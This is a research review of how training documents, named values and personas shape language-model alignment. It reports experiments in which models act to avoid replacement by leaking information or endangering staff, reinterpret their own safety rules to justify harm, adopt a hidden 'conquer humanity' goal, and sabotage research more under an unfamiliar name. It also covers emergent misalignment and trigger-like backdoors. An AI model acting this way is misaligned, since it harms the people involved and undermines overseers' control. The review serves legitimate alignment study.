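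In models with 3 billion parameters, early exposure reduced risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas by 19 percentage points more than late exposure, which was no better than none. In models with 1.7 billion parameters, the difference between early and late exposure was only about 4 points. But late exposure worked at least as well as early exposure at making models resist users who try to trick them into helping with harmful requests.

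Tice and colleagues found a smaller disadvantage to starting late. With no system prompt, their finished assistants chose the misaligned action 13% of the time when the documents about good AI conduct ran throughout pretraining and 15% when they came in a short final stage, but 24% when they came only in midtraining. Timing can't explain why Anthropic's and OpenAI's results conflict, since both added their documents after pretraining.

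The early advantage in moral dilemmas also appeared only when the later conversations showed an assistant with the same character as the one in the comments. Minder and colleagues haven't tested whether it survives reinforcement learning. If documents in general help only when later conversations match them, that could help explain why OpenAI's pipeline, which had no safety training, showed so little benefit. This is speculative because Minder and colleagues' comments are a different kind of text from OpenAI's documents.

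The same training may affect models differently, in ways that nobody can yet predict. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) used midtraining to confine bad behavior to a specially marked context. They found a benefit in a model with 120 billion parameters, but it did not hold reliably in models from the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

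Differences between tests are the best-supported explanation for part of the disagreement, because OpenAI ran all its tests on the same three models. The documents had the most effect on the questions most similar to them and almost none on the least similar. Tice and colleagues relied on questions similar to their documents, so they would probably have reported a weaker effect with OpenAI's chat and agent tests. But similarity can't explain all of the disagreement, because Anthropic's stories and Google DeepMind's documents helped in agent scenarios that looked nothing like them.

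Pressure on the model may matter as well as distance. According to *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Cho, Tice and colleagues found in *Constitutional midtraining* (2026) that documents about a constitution helped in several settings, but that after finetuning on conversations, they helped less when a model had to resist active pressure or handle a conflict. In Anthropic's results, by contrast, the largest reported gain came in a scenario that threatened the model with deletion. Separating the explanations would require training one model on constitutional documents and another on Tice and colleagues' dilemmas, putting copies of each through both companies' later training, and giving all the copies the same tests.

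## Does naming a value settle how the model will generalize?

Naming a value in training documents can decide how a model extends demonstrations that fit several values equally well. It does not do so reliably, and a small number of demonstrations that favor another value can undo it. The argument for expecting more, which might be called the argument from naming, has four steps:

1. Demonstrations fit many concepts. An assistant that keeps admitting its mistakes might value honesty, fear being caught, or just have a habit of apologizing.
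2. The model already connects the word "honesty" to a concept it learned in pretraining.
3. Documents state that the assistant admits its mistakes because it values honesty.
4. The model therefore extends the demonstrations according to its concept of honesty, and acts honestly in situations that nobody demonstrated.

Few people dispute the first step, but the fourth doesn't follow from the other three. The word "honesty" may stand for a different concept in the model than the one the developer means. The model may have the right concept and use it to talk about honesty, but not to decide what to do. Or the concept may guide the model's choices in familiar cases without determining what honesty requires in a new one.

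### The same cheese, two values

Li and colleagues tested the argument in a small experiment about cream cheese. They wrote two specifications, or accounts of how a model should behave. One attributed the assistant's taste in cheese to a preference for affordable and accessible things, and the other to a preference for things associated with American culture. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on documents about a different specification, then finetuned both on the same conversations about cheese.

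The two copies generalized differently. The affordability copy preferred cheaper items in areas the conversations never touched, such as art, transportation and fashion. The America copy took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The finetuning data were the same, so the difference must come from the documents.

This doesn't yet show that the documents changed what the model learned from the cheese, since they might have shifted its preferences by themselves. Li and colleagues found that copies that read the documents but never saw the cheese conversations expressed the values less strongly than copies that had both. The standard set out earlier also requires subtracting whatever the cheese conversations do alone:

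interaction = T(documents and cheese) − T(cheese only) − T(documents only) + T(neither),

where T is how strongly the model's answers favor the value. To meet the standard, the result must be positive.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* repeated the experiment on six models and calculated this for both values in each. For Llama, the interaction was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.21) for the America documents but −0.04 for the affordability documents, with an interval that includes zero. Of the twelve results, six were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. In three of the models, the America documents produced stronger pro-American answers without the cheese conversations than with them.

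A developer who only wants a model to favor affordable things may not care whether the model absorbs that value directly from the documents or uses them to interpret the demonstrations. The difference matters for the argument from naming, because its third step assumes that the model uses the documents to interpret the demonstrations. This evidence suggests that models sometimes do that and sometimes absorb the value directly.

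### From conversations to an agent's choices

Li and colleagues also ran a safety test similar to the blackmail scenario. A company's email agent learns that the company may replace it, and can try to prevent this by, for example, leaking proprietary information or putting an employee in danger. The specification for this experiment explains how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't reason that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The demonstrations were single exchanges in ordinary conversation, with no tools and no threat of replacement.

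These are the average rates of harmful action:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

The middle row is the fairest baseline. It follows the first stage of deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model to reason about its specification before it answers. Compared with that baseline, the documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5 and a modest one to Qwen3, where the demonstrations had most of the effect. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* measured the released models again and found the same baseline rates, with rates of 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3 when the documents were included. In that measurement, the documents changed Qwen3's rate by only about three percentage points.

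Documents can also replace many demonstrations. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of demonstrations from 1,250 to 80,000. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about a fortieth as many demonstrations to reach the same rate of harmful action. Qwen3 needed about a tenth as many when the demonstrations included reasoning. But with enough of those demonstrations, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Both versions' rates of harmful action were then close to zero, so the test could no longer distinguish them. Li and colleagues think this suggests the advantage might not last through heavy reasoning training. Similarly, OpenAI found that the effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after such training.

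The results are good evidence that training an agent on documents about a specification can change how it acts in settings far from its demonstrations. They are weaker evidence for the argument from naming, because the documents not only named a value but also gave reasons to resist specific temptations that later appeared in the test, such as harming someone to avoid being replaced.

### Which concept does the word pick out?

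A word can affect a model in ways you wouldn't predict from its ordinary meaning. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, found a clear case while adding new words to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model. They trained only the vector for one new word, so that asking for an answer described by that word produced a single sentence. When they then asked the model for synonyms of the new word, one of its suggestions was "lack".

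When Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma for "a lack answer," its average answer fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same word cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's median answer from 37 sentences to 4. No English speaker would use "lack" to ask for a short answer, and the researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

Single-word synonyms were also poor substitutes for what the model had learned. Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, the new words moved the model's behavior 92% of the way from its default to that of the training examples. The model's own longer descriptions of those words moved it 83% of the way, and the first synonym it offered moved it only 25%. These concepts are mostly matters of style, and "honesty" has a much richer history in pretraining text than an invented word does. Still, a developer who relies on one familiar word should check how it affects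 the model's behavior, and a full description is probably safer than a label.

If inherited meanings are the problem, a developer could avoid them by inventing a word and defining it in documents. O'Brien and colleagues tried this with a learned neologism, a new token whose meaning comes only from training. They used it to name a "quarantine" mode to which they wanted to confine bad behavior, and defined it with about 300 million tokens of documents describing AI systems that misbehave in this mode and act normally outside it. They then finetuned a 120-billion-parameter model on harmful medical, financial and sports advice, using prompts that placed it in the mode, and tested it without the token.

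The model gave harmful advice 21% of the time, compared with 49% for a model given the same finetuning prompts but no documents. Across six broader tests of misalignment, the rates were 17% and 41%. So the label had little effect until documents gave it a meaning. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, likewise found that a new token needs a trained meaning to work well as this kind of label. Even with that meaning, it failed to contain some traits, including sycophancy and harassment.

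But O'Brien and colleagues' model learned a meaning for the token that differed somewhat from the one in the documents. In three control versions, the documents gave the token a harmless meaning, such as a special mode in which an AI relates every question to baking. Averaged over these versions, harmful advice still fell by 9 percentage points and broader misalignment by 13, compared with 32 and 20 points when the documents described unsafe behavior. Much of the reduction in broader misalignment therefore came from having a special mode, whatever the documents said about it. The content mattered more in reinforcement learning, where the harmless versions failed to contain the misbehavior.

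The boundary of the concept was also in the wrong place. The researchers left out the token and told the model in plain English what mode it was in:

| Mode named in the prompt | Harmful advice | Broader misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 17% |
| Sandbox | 38% | 27% |
| Simulation | 43% | 33% |
| Quarantine | 51% | 37% |

When the prompt contained the word "quarantine", the model behaved about as badly as one that had never read the documents. The same prompts had produced almost no misalignment before the finetuning on harmful advice, so the wording alone didn't cause it. In the models trained with reinforcement learning, even a prompt that negated the quarantine instruction often brought the misbehavior back. The model had evidently learned to associate misbehavior with being told about an unusual mode, rather than with the condition the documents specified.

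Training on more documents did not fix this, as misalignment was lowest at 300 million tokens and higher again at 1.8 billion. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns the misbehavior in the documents more readily than the condition attached to it. The procedure also did no better overall than inoculation prompting, which during the harmful finetuning simply tells the model in plain English to give harmful advice.

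### Does the concept govern choice?

A model can understand a value as its developer intended and still choose by some other standard. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* set two standards against each other in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading crews to voyages. One standard is a seven-clause Charter. To qualify for a voyage, a crew must have enough skill, fewer than three voyages so far that week, and any specialty the voyage requires. Among the crews that qualify, the one with the fewest voyages that year goes first, and three more clauses settle ties. None of the clauses concerns price. The other standard is profit, which means hiring the cheapest crew.

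In the ambiguous demonstrations, both standards select the same crew. One example concerns a voyage of difficulty 4 that needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest has skill 5 and charges a fee of 40 coins, a daily rate of 20 per sailor and a supplement of 65. The total is

40 + (20 × 3 × 5) + 65 = 405 coins.

The next-cheapest crew costs 510. Kest is the only crew with a skill of at least 4, so it is also the choice under the Charter. The demonstrated reply names Kest and gives no reason.

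The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the Charter, documents about clerks who maximize profit, or unrelated text. After general training as an assistant, each copy trained on 8,192 demonstrations. The researchers then tested the copies on voyages where the Charter and profit pointed to different crews. These are the shares of choices that followed the Charter:

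| Documents | All demonstrations ambiguous | 164 replaced with ones favoring profit | 164 replaced with ones favoring the Charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% | 92% |
| Unrelated text | 37% | 5% | 77% |
| Profit | 5% | 0% | 38% |

The results in the first column are what the argument from naming predicts, and they are stronger than those of the cheese experiment. With identical demonstrations, one set of documents raised the figure from 37% to 90%, and the other lowered it to 5%. Charter documents had a similar but smaller effect on Gemma 3 models with 12 and 27 billion parameters, and no effect on the model with 4 billion.

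In the second column, replacing 2% of the demonstrations cut Charter-following from 90% to 13%, only eight points above a model never trained on documents about the Charter. Increasing the documents to a billion tokens raised the figure only to 17%.

The size of the drop is less surprising than it seems, because the ambiguous demonstrations contain no evidence about which standard to follow. Consider an idealized learner that weighs just these two standards. Suppose that a clerk who follows the Charter would hire the cheapest crew by mistake in 40% of conflicts, and that a clerk who pursues profit would do so in only 60%. Each demonstration that favors profit then multiplies the odds of profit by 60/40, or 1.5, while each ambiguous one leaves them unchanged:

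odds after = odds before × 1^8,028 × 1.5^164.

The last factor is more than 10^28. Even with such error-prone clerks, the learner would need an extremely strong prior belief in the Charter to keep following it. Gradient descent doesn't carry out this calculation, but the comparison shows that 164 examples can be a lot of evidence when the other 8,028 don't bear on the question. The experiment therefore shows that a developer can't count on demonstrations leaving a question open, since a large training set could easily contain a few hundred examples that reward the wrong motive. It doesn't show that documents have a weak influence when demonstrations do leave a question open.

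In the third column, the model with profit documents resisted contrary demonstrations much better, following the Charter 38% of the time, compared with 77% for the model with unrelated text. It still hired the cheapest crew slightly more often than the Charter's choice. This may be because profit is familiar from pretraining, whereas the Charter is an invented list of clauses. That explanation would fit the second step of the argument from naming, but the researchers didn't test it.

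The reversal did not show up in conversation. The Charter model scored about the same on a quiz about the clauses after the ambiguous demonstrations as after the altered ones. It was also about as likely to recite the clauses, to endorse following rules over making money, and to apply the Charter's fictional criteria to unrelated questions, such as how to choose between two equally qualified nurses. The 164 examples changed how the model picked a crew, but not its recall of the clauses or how it described itself.

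The Charter still had some influence on those choices. After purely ambiguous demonstrations, the model kept choosing the Charter's crew even as the researchers raised that crew's price. After the 164 contrary demonstrations, it chose the crew less often as the price rose. The model seems to have gone from applying the Charter as a rule to weighing it against cost, usually in favor of cost.

Using the Charter's name more often didn't help. When the researchers reminded a 27-billion-parameter model in the test prompt to follow the Charter, its choices did not improve significantly. They improved only when the prompt listed the rules themselves. For a smaller model, the researchers wrapped the demonstrated replies in remarks such as "sign-off complete under the Charter", which also had little effect. The name evidently made a model talk about the rules but didn't make it apply them to its choices.

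The study's rerun of the email-agent experiment answers a different objection, that the Charter demonstrations were mostly uninformative. In this case, the ordinary demonstrations all showed conduct that followed the specification. The researchers replaced some with answers that violated it and measured harmful actions by Qwen2.5:

| Demonstrations that violate the specification | Without documents | With documents |
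|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 65% | 31% |

With 98% of the demonstrations still showing the right behavior, the idealized learner would barely have changed, but the model with documents went from 6% harmful actions to 31%. The documents still helped, cutting the rate at that level by more than half. However, harmful actions rose by 25 points with the documents and 21 without them, so the documents lowered the starting rate but did not reduce the increase. At 20% violations, the model with documents was back to the released model's rate. Qwen3 was less sensitive and did not reach that point until 80% violations.

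The method of later training also matters. The researchers trained a version of Gemma 4 that could reason in writing on the Charter documents, then used reinforcement learning on ambiguous voyages instead of finetuning on demonstrated answers. Without written reasoning, the documents raised Charter-following by only 8 points, and models trained with and without them mostly hired the cheapest crew. A plausible explanation is that reinforcement learning rewards whatever method the model already uses to reach the right answer, and this model tended to choose by price from the start.

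When the model could reason in writing, the documents helped somewhat more, though reinforcement learning slightly reduced the benefit. In its written reasoning, the model often used the Charter to narrow down the options, and sometimes quoted phrases it had seen only in the documents, but then chose the cheapest crew anyway. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

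### How does the concept apply to new cases?

Even a model that chooses by the named standard must work out what that standard requires in cases no demonstration covers. To test this, the researchers used demonstrations in which the Charter and profit always conflicted and the clerk always followed the Charter. Only five of the Charter's seven clauses decided the outcome in these demonstrations. The model had read about the other two, the held-out rules, but no demonstration showed a clerk applying them. One bars crews that have already completed three voyages that week, and the other settles certain ties in favor of the crew with more deferrals.

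Models followed the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the two held-out clauses, GLM-4.5-Air scored 19% without the documents and 53% with them, while the 27-billion-parameter Gemma scored 26% and 37%. GLM-4.5-Air's gain is substantial for clauses that no demonstration covered, and it resembles the partial spread to undemonstrated reward-model biases. But a model that had taken "the Charter" to mean all seven clauses would have scored close to 100% on these two as well.

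Part of the gain depended on worked examples in the documents. About half of the Charter documents work through a specific case. One memo compares four crews that have each made 14 voyages that year and waited 18 days, and shows that the voyage goes to Pearltide because it has four deferrals. The rest describe the rules more generally. When the researchers replaced the worked examples for the two held-out rules with general descriptions, the gain on those rules shrank in both models.

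In a separate test, the researchers removed the worked cases for every clause and gave a 12-billion-parameter Gemma ambiguous demonstrations. Charter-following on the demonstrated clauses had risen from 22% to 65% with the usual documents, but rose only to 37% without worked cases. The effect of description alone may be even smaller, because the study's example of a general document includes a short hypothetical about two crews with different numbers of deferrals.

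The same study's other invented world gives a worse result. "Python 4" is a fictional version of the programming language Python with eight unusual rules. The demonstrations used four of them, such as ending every line with two semicolons. The other four appeared only in documents. They include writing AND in capitals and multiplying nested lists as matrices with the @ sign. The researchers then gave the models problems that each called for a particular rule. These are the rates at which models used the four held-out rules:

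| Model | Before demonstrations | After 256 examples | After 1,024 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 48% | 25% | 9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60% | 59% | 24% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 75% | 68% | 50% |

After training on the documents alone, the models used the held-out rules fairly often, while models without the documents almost never did. Demonstrations of the other four rules then made the models better at those four and worse at the held-out rules, which they had seen only in the documents. On larger programming problems that called for a held-out rule, the models usually avoided using it, for example by writing out a matrix multiplication step by step.

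A likely cause is how the researchers chose the demonstrations. They kept only programs that contained none of the held-out features, so the models trained on hundreds of Python 4 programs that never used AND, for example. Such training could reasonably teach a model that Python 4 differs from ordinary Python in only four ways. The documents also described the held-out features, but the demonstrations seem to have changed what the models associated with the name "Python 4". In one further run, reinforcement learning with written reasoning raised the use of held-out rules, but only to about 20%, while use of the demonstrated rules passed 70%.

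Defenders of the argument from naming can reasonably reply that a name works by connecting to a rich concept the model already has, and that in both experiments the researchers deliberately invented worlds where no such concept exists. Nothing in pretraining would lead a model from a rule about specialties to one about deferrals, or from double semicolons to a capital AND. But pretraining text does connect the honest way to report a number with the honest way to describe a mistake. The invented rules are therefore better evidence about specific policies that a developer makes up than about familiar virtues like honesty.

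For more familiar values, reasons seem to help. Li and colleagues compared three specifications for their email agent that shared the same five rules. The first stated only the rules. The second added explanations of the values behind them, and the third, at about the same length as the second, added detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions. They also reduced what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm:

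| Specification | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

A model that misuses a policy has learned the rule, and the rule influences its reasoning, but the model applies it against its purpose. An explanation makes this misuse harder by stating the purpose. However, each specification shaped the demonstrations as well as the documents, so the comparison doesn't show how much the explanations in the documents contributed.

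Explanations also can't supply an answer that the specification leaves open. The Charter gives exactly one result whenever any crew qualifies, but a specification for a general assistant does not. Anthropic generated more than 300,000 queries that force models from four companies to trade one value against another, and found thousands of cases where the models' specifications contradict themselves or allow more than one reading. In those cases, a model could attach the right concept to every word and act on all of them, but the specification still wouldn't determine how much honesty to give up for kindness.

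## Is the model adopting a goal or playing a character?

Training often seems to select and reshape a character that the model can already represent. This leaves open whether the model has a goal, because characters have goals too. But a character's goal may disappear when its name or situation changes, which affects what developers should test. The most informative experiments change the character's name or situation, challenge its claims, or train one of its traits and check for the others.

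### Three accounts

When a prompt opens with a description of a helpful assistant, the most plausible continuation is what such an assistant would write. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, conclude that a chatbot is playing a part with no true voice behind it, and that it is "role-play all the way down". On this account, a chatbot that pleads for its survival is playing a character that wants to survive.

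Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to an improvising actor because it doesn't settle on one character in advance. Suppose a user asks it to think of an object for a game of twenty questions. A person would pick one, but the model only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and regenerates that reply several times, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. If they are right, an assistant holds its aims just as loosely. A user could steer it into playing another character, and a story about a threatened AI could lead it to play the self-protecting machine of science fiction. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about base models, and they note that later training might blur the line between the model and its characters.

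Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply a similar idea to finished assistants in *The Persona Selection Model*. They propose that a model learns to simulate many personas in pretraining, and that later training refines its picture of one of them, the Assistant. They predict that training on an example will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response in that situation.

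On a strict version of this account, each example works as evidence about who the Assistant is. If the only candidates are an honest programmer and a malicious one, then

odds of malice after = odds of malice before × p(response | malicious) / p(response | honest).

Suppose the probability that a programmer is malicious starts at 1%, a malicious programmer leaves a security hole half the time, and an honest one does so 1% of the time. One insecure program raises the probability of malice to about 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both kinds of programmer would have written it, so the probability would stay at 1%. This fits the finding that a harmless reason for the code prevents emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues explain Pangolin's use of German by treating a description of the Assistant as evidence too.

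Persona selection therefore predicts that a model will acquire all the traits that go together in a character, even when training demonstrates only one of them. Marks and colleagues consider the strict version of persona selection somewhat too strong, partly because later training creates some internal features that base models lack.

Another position is that, whatever lies behind the role, a model has a goal for practical purposes if it pursues an end in many situations, finds new means when the old ones fail and resists being talked out of it. Shanahan and colleagues come close to this view themselves when they write that once an agent can send email, the distinction between playing the part of an agent that acts for itself and really acting for itself starts to look "a little moot". Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, use "belief"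 in a similar way. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which we credit a system with beliefs and desires when doing so helps predict its behavior.

Under the practical view, a goal should keep guiding the model's behavior through irrelevant changes, such as a new name for the AI. The view implies nothing about the inside of the network. It is compatible with persona selection, since training might select a character whose goal then guides the model in every context.

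### From a few facts to a whole character

In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned a model on outdated names for birds. Hahm and colleagues recount that the model then behaved more broadly as if it belonged to the 19th century. In an example cited by Marks and colleagues, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. Bird names aren't directly connected to the number of states, but a person who uses those names is likely to believe there are 38. The training might instead have led the model to imitate an old document rather than an old-fashioned speaker, and the result doesn't show which.

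Harmless biographical facts in a prompt can have a similar effect. Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B up to 32 first-person questions and answers about the life of a historical figure, such as Charles Darwin or Marie Curie. The facts suggested who the person was but never gave the name. The researchers then asked the model for its name, birthplace, era, occupation and the most important person in its life.

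With four facts or fewer, the model almost never answered as the historical figure. With ten facts it did so 25% of the time, and with 32 facts 50% of the time. That 50% is an average across figures. The model took on some of the more famous ones 80% to 100% of the time and some of the more obscure ones never. We would expect this if the model uses the facts to select a character, because it can only select one it knows well enough to recognize. The role-play account predicts the same result, so the experiment supports both.

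### Training one trait brings out another

Hahm and colleagues tested persona selection more directly by inventing their own characters, including Ducky. For each character they used 1,000 documents, such as encyclopedia entries, news articles and excerpts from novels, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. They then finetuned on 1,000 questions and answers that displayed only the character's first trait. A later experiment added documents about a third trait.

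| Character | Trait shown in the answers | Second trait, only in documents | Third trait, only in documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | Loves owls | Loves acacia trees | Names Gumi as its favorite city |
| Quanquer | Is fascinated by quantum mechanics and quantum computing | Wants to conquer humanity | Wants a Dyson sphere built around Polaris |
| Ducky | Explains science like a rubber duck | Urges users to give up human friends | Recommends whisky as a birthday present for classmates |

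Only the two stages together brought out the second trait, at the rates of 23% to 93% given earlier. Those rates don't depend on one grader, since two other AI judges scored the same responses and found nearly the same range. Hahm and colleagues call the link between the traits a behavioral coupling. They explored it further in Qwen3.5-9B:

| Test after training on the documents | Acaciawl | Quanquer | Ducky |
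|---|---|---|---|
| Second trait, after finetuning on a similar but different first trait | 0% and 9% | 0% and 10% | 0% and 4% |
| Second trait, after a prompt asks for the first trait | 56% | 47% | 45% |
| Third trait, after finetuning on the first trait | 100% | 71% | 64% |
| First trait, after finetuning on the second trait | 100% | 97% | 0% |

The first row shows that further finetuning alone does not bring out the second trait. When the researchers trained the model to love cats or eagles instead of owls, it rarely named the acacia, whereas training on the documented first traits had brought out the second in 49% to 93% of responses. Persona selection easily explains the difference, since a love of eagles is evidence that the Assistant is not Acaciawl.

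The test in the second row involved no further training. The researchers gave the model a system prompt such as "You are deeply fascinated by quantum mechanics and quantum computing" and asked about its ultimate goal. About half of its answers gave conquering humanity as the goal, though the rate for Quanquer ranged from 21% to 62% across three versions of the prompt. The model that had not been trained on the documents never gave such an answer. A harmless instruction can therefore lead a model to act as a character with a harmful aim, and ordinary testing might never reveal this.

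For the third row, the researchers added 1,000 documents that paired the second trait with the third. None of these used the original character's name, and an AI judge that checked every document found none that described the first and third traits together. The model still combined the two sets of documents. This is surprising because models in the two-hop experiments could not silently combine two invented facts from separate documents. Perhaps training on the first trait activates the second throughout the network, so the model has only one further link to follow, but nobody has tested this.

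Ducky is the exception in the last row. After training on answers that discouraged friendships, the model did not start talking like a duck. Hahm and colleagues point out that these answers were written in an ordinary voice, so the training may have discouraged talking like a duck. The explanation under persona selection is similar, because a character who discourages friendships but doesn't sound like a duck is probably not Ducky.

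These results are good evidence that a model can learn traits together, but weaker evidence that it represents them as belonging to a character. For Acaciawl, the researchers told the model that wrote the documents to include statements linking the two preferences. One such statement was that anyone who prefers an animal other than the owl also prefers a tree other than the acacia. The trained model could have learned that rule without representing anyone called Acaciawl. The instructions for Ducky contained no such rule, and the traits still became linked, although only in one direction.

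Hahm and colleagues also tested whether the two traits are linked inside the network. They built a steering vector for the first trait and added it to the model trained on the documents. At the best settings, this produced the second trait in 60% to 90% of responses. After they removed the part of the vector that pointed toward the second trait, the figure was still 60% to 80%, so overlap between the two directions does not fully explain the effect. They tried many settings with only ten responses each, and these figures are the best results, but no setting produced the second trait in a model that had not been trained on the documents.

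Developers can break a coupling once they know about it. When the researchers trained the model away from the second trait before finetuning it on the first, the second trait never appeared. The difficult part is finding the coupling. The Quanquer result is also limited evidence about goals, because the model was only asked what its goal was and had no opportunity to pursue one.

### Do models believe the parts they play?

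If a model merely plays Darwin, it should write what Darwin would have written while still representing modern science as true. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this with truth probes, the classifiers introduced earlier, on ten historical figures and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, they compared false statements the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, with false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected.

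The researchers tried several ways of producing the character. Ordinary persona finetuning used 300 questions answered in character. A deeper method, Open Character Training, starts from a short account of the character's voice and outlook. It uses DPO to train the model to prefer answers that fit this account, then finetunes it on self-descriptions written as the character. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on bad medical advice to produce emergent misalignment.

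The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers scaled the probe's scores so that false statements average 0 and true ones average 1. The other columns come from two tests in which the model had already asserted a false claim. In one, the user replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, the model answered a further question that depended on the claim.

| Training | Shift in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
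|---|---|---|---|
| Persona finetuning | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Prompts and biographical facts also barely changed the probe scores, even though prompting made the model identify as the character every time. With ordinary persona finetuning, the model usually withdrew the false claim when challenged, often while still speaking as the character. It defended 65% of the claims that were both true and accepted in the character's time, so it was not giving in to every challenge. The model was evidently using something other than the character's outlook to decide which claims to defend.

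This supports a distinction between playing a role and believing it. It also challenges the idea that there is only role-play, because something stayed fixed when the role changed. Shanahan and colleagues could reply that the probe detects which statements are presented as true in most text, and that this isn't anyone's belief. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may track coherence or likelihood instead.

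On the practical view, the model with ordinary persona finetuning does not hold Darwin's beliefs, while the model with character training comes much closer to holding them. The character-trained model denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. Its behavior was about as firm as the misaligned model's, although its probe score moved less than half as far.

The figures for emergent misalignment are not strictly comparable with the others. The +0.28 shift is for statements that deny historical atrocities or endorse the people responsible, the group that shifted most, while the 56% covers a wider set of false statements. The same model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of a standard set of open-ended questions, so a large internal change can accompany fairly rare bad behavior. The amount of training does not explain why this model shifted more, since models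 trained on characters with the same recipe and number of examples still shifted less. In Qwen 3 8B the shifts were in the same order but smaller, at +0.04, +0.09 and +0.15.

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a persona, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes the model's worldview. That would count against a version of persona selection in which all training works like a stronger prompt. But the result is consistent with persona selection if the Assistant is playing Darwin. The researchers tested the historical models with a prompt that named the character, so the Assistant could have kept its own beliefs while playing the part. On this explanation, training on bad medical advice would change the Assistant itself. The experiment doesn't test this explanation, and it measures beliefs about facts rather than aims.

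### Is the Assistant just another part?

A fully trained assistant may be more closely related to its usual character than to Darwin. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) argue that later training changes what the model does. Pretraining teaches it to predict text that it cannot influence. Later training typically adjusts only how the model writes the Assistant's lines, and when the model is used, those lines become part of what it reads next. A model might therefore learn to recognize its own output and treat it as something it is doing.

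Their main measure is entropy, which captures how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over every possible token and p is its probability. When Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read its own chat responses, the median was 0.02 nats, which is close to certainty. On ordinary web text it was 1.74 nats, about the uncertainty of choosing among six equally likely tokens.

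Chat responses may simply be easier to predict than web text, so the researchers had five models read one another's answers to the same 20 prompts. Each model had the lowest entropy on its own answers. The base version of Llama showed no such pattern. The researchers then had the finished Llama write and read text as eight different personas. Entropy was lower when the same persona wrote and read the text, and it was lowest when that persona was the default Assistant, so the Assistant has a special status among the personas the model can play.

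Another experiment is relevant to the game of twenty questions. Researchers asked the model to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, then repeated this with seven other subjects. Across 50 attempts, the finished model made the same choice much more often than the base model did. To see whether the finished model stored its choice, the researchers let it answer, then replaced its internal record of the user's request with one from a request about a specific food, such as haggis. When asked about the start of its answer, the model wrongly said that someone else had written it. The researchers produced this error in all eight subjects, which suggests that the model compares what it has written with a stored intention.

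Base models may improvise in the way Shanahan and colleagues describe, but finished assistants make some commitments before they start to write. Choosing a food is still far from having a goal, so the result shows only that we can't reliably infer how an assistant holds its aims from the fact that a base model doesn't commit to a secret object.

The Assistant's preferences can also affect text that it isn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide whether Claude would solve a problem about dice (heads) or write a program for poisoning a city's water supply (tails). The model continued the user's message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It favored the more agreeable task across 50 versions of the message, including those that swapped heads and tails, while its base model typically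 gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

That is evidence against the view that an assistant is still a pure predictor of text, because a pure predictor's forecast of a fair coin wouldn't depend on which task Claude prefers. It is still unclear what has the preference. The whole model might have acquired the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits might leak into every character the model writes. Marks and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that the model might have learned to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like.

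### What happens when the name changes?

Two measurements by Kutasov and colleagues, both mentioned earlier, test how much good conduct depends on the character's name. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 was given a scenario with an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. It behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude, though it still misbehaved fairly often as Claude.

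This finding separates the two accounts better than most. Replacing the name Claude weakened the effect, as we would expect if training had mainly improved a character called Claude. If the model itself had the goal of behaving well, a new name should have made little difference. Another possible explanation is that an unfamiliar name makes the scenario look like fiction, so the model behaves as if nothing real is at stake. Either explanation should worry developers, because companies give assistants built on these models many different names.

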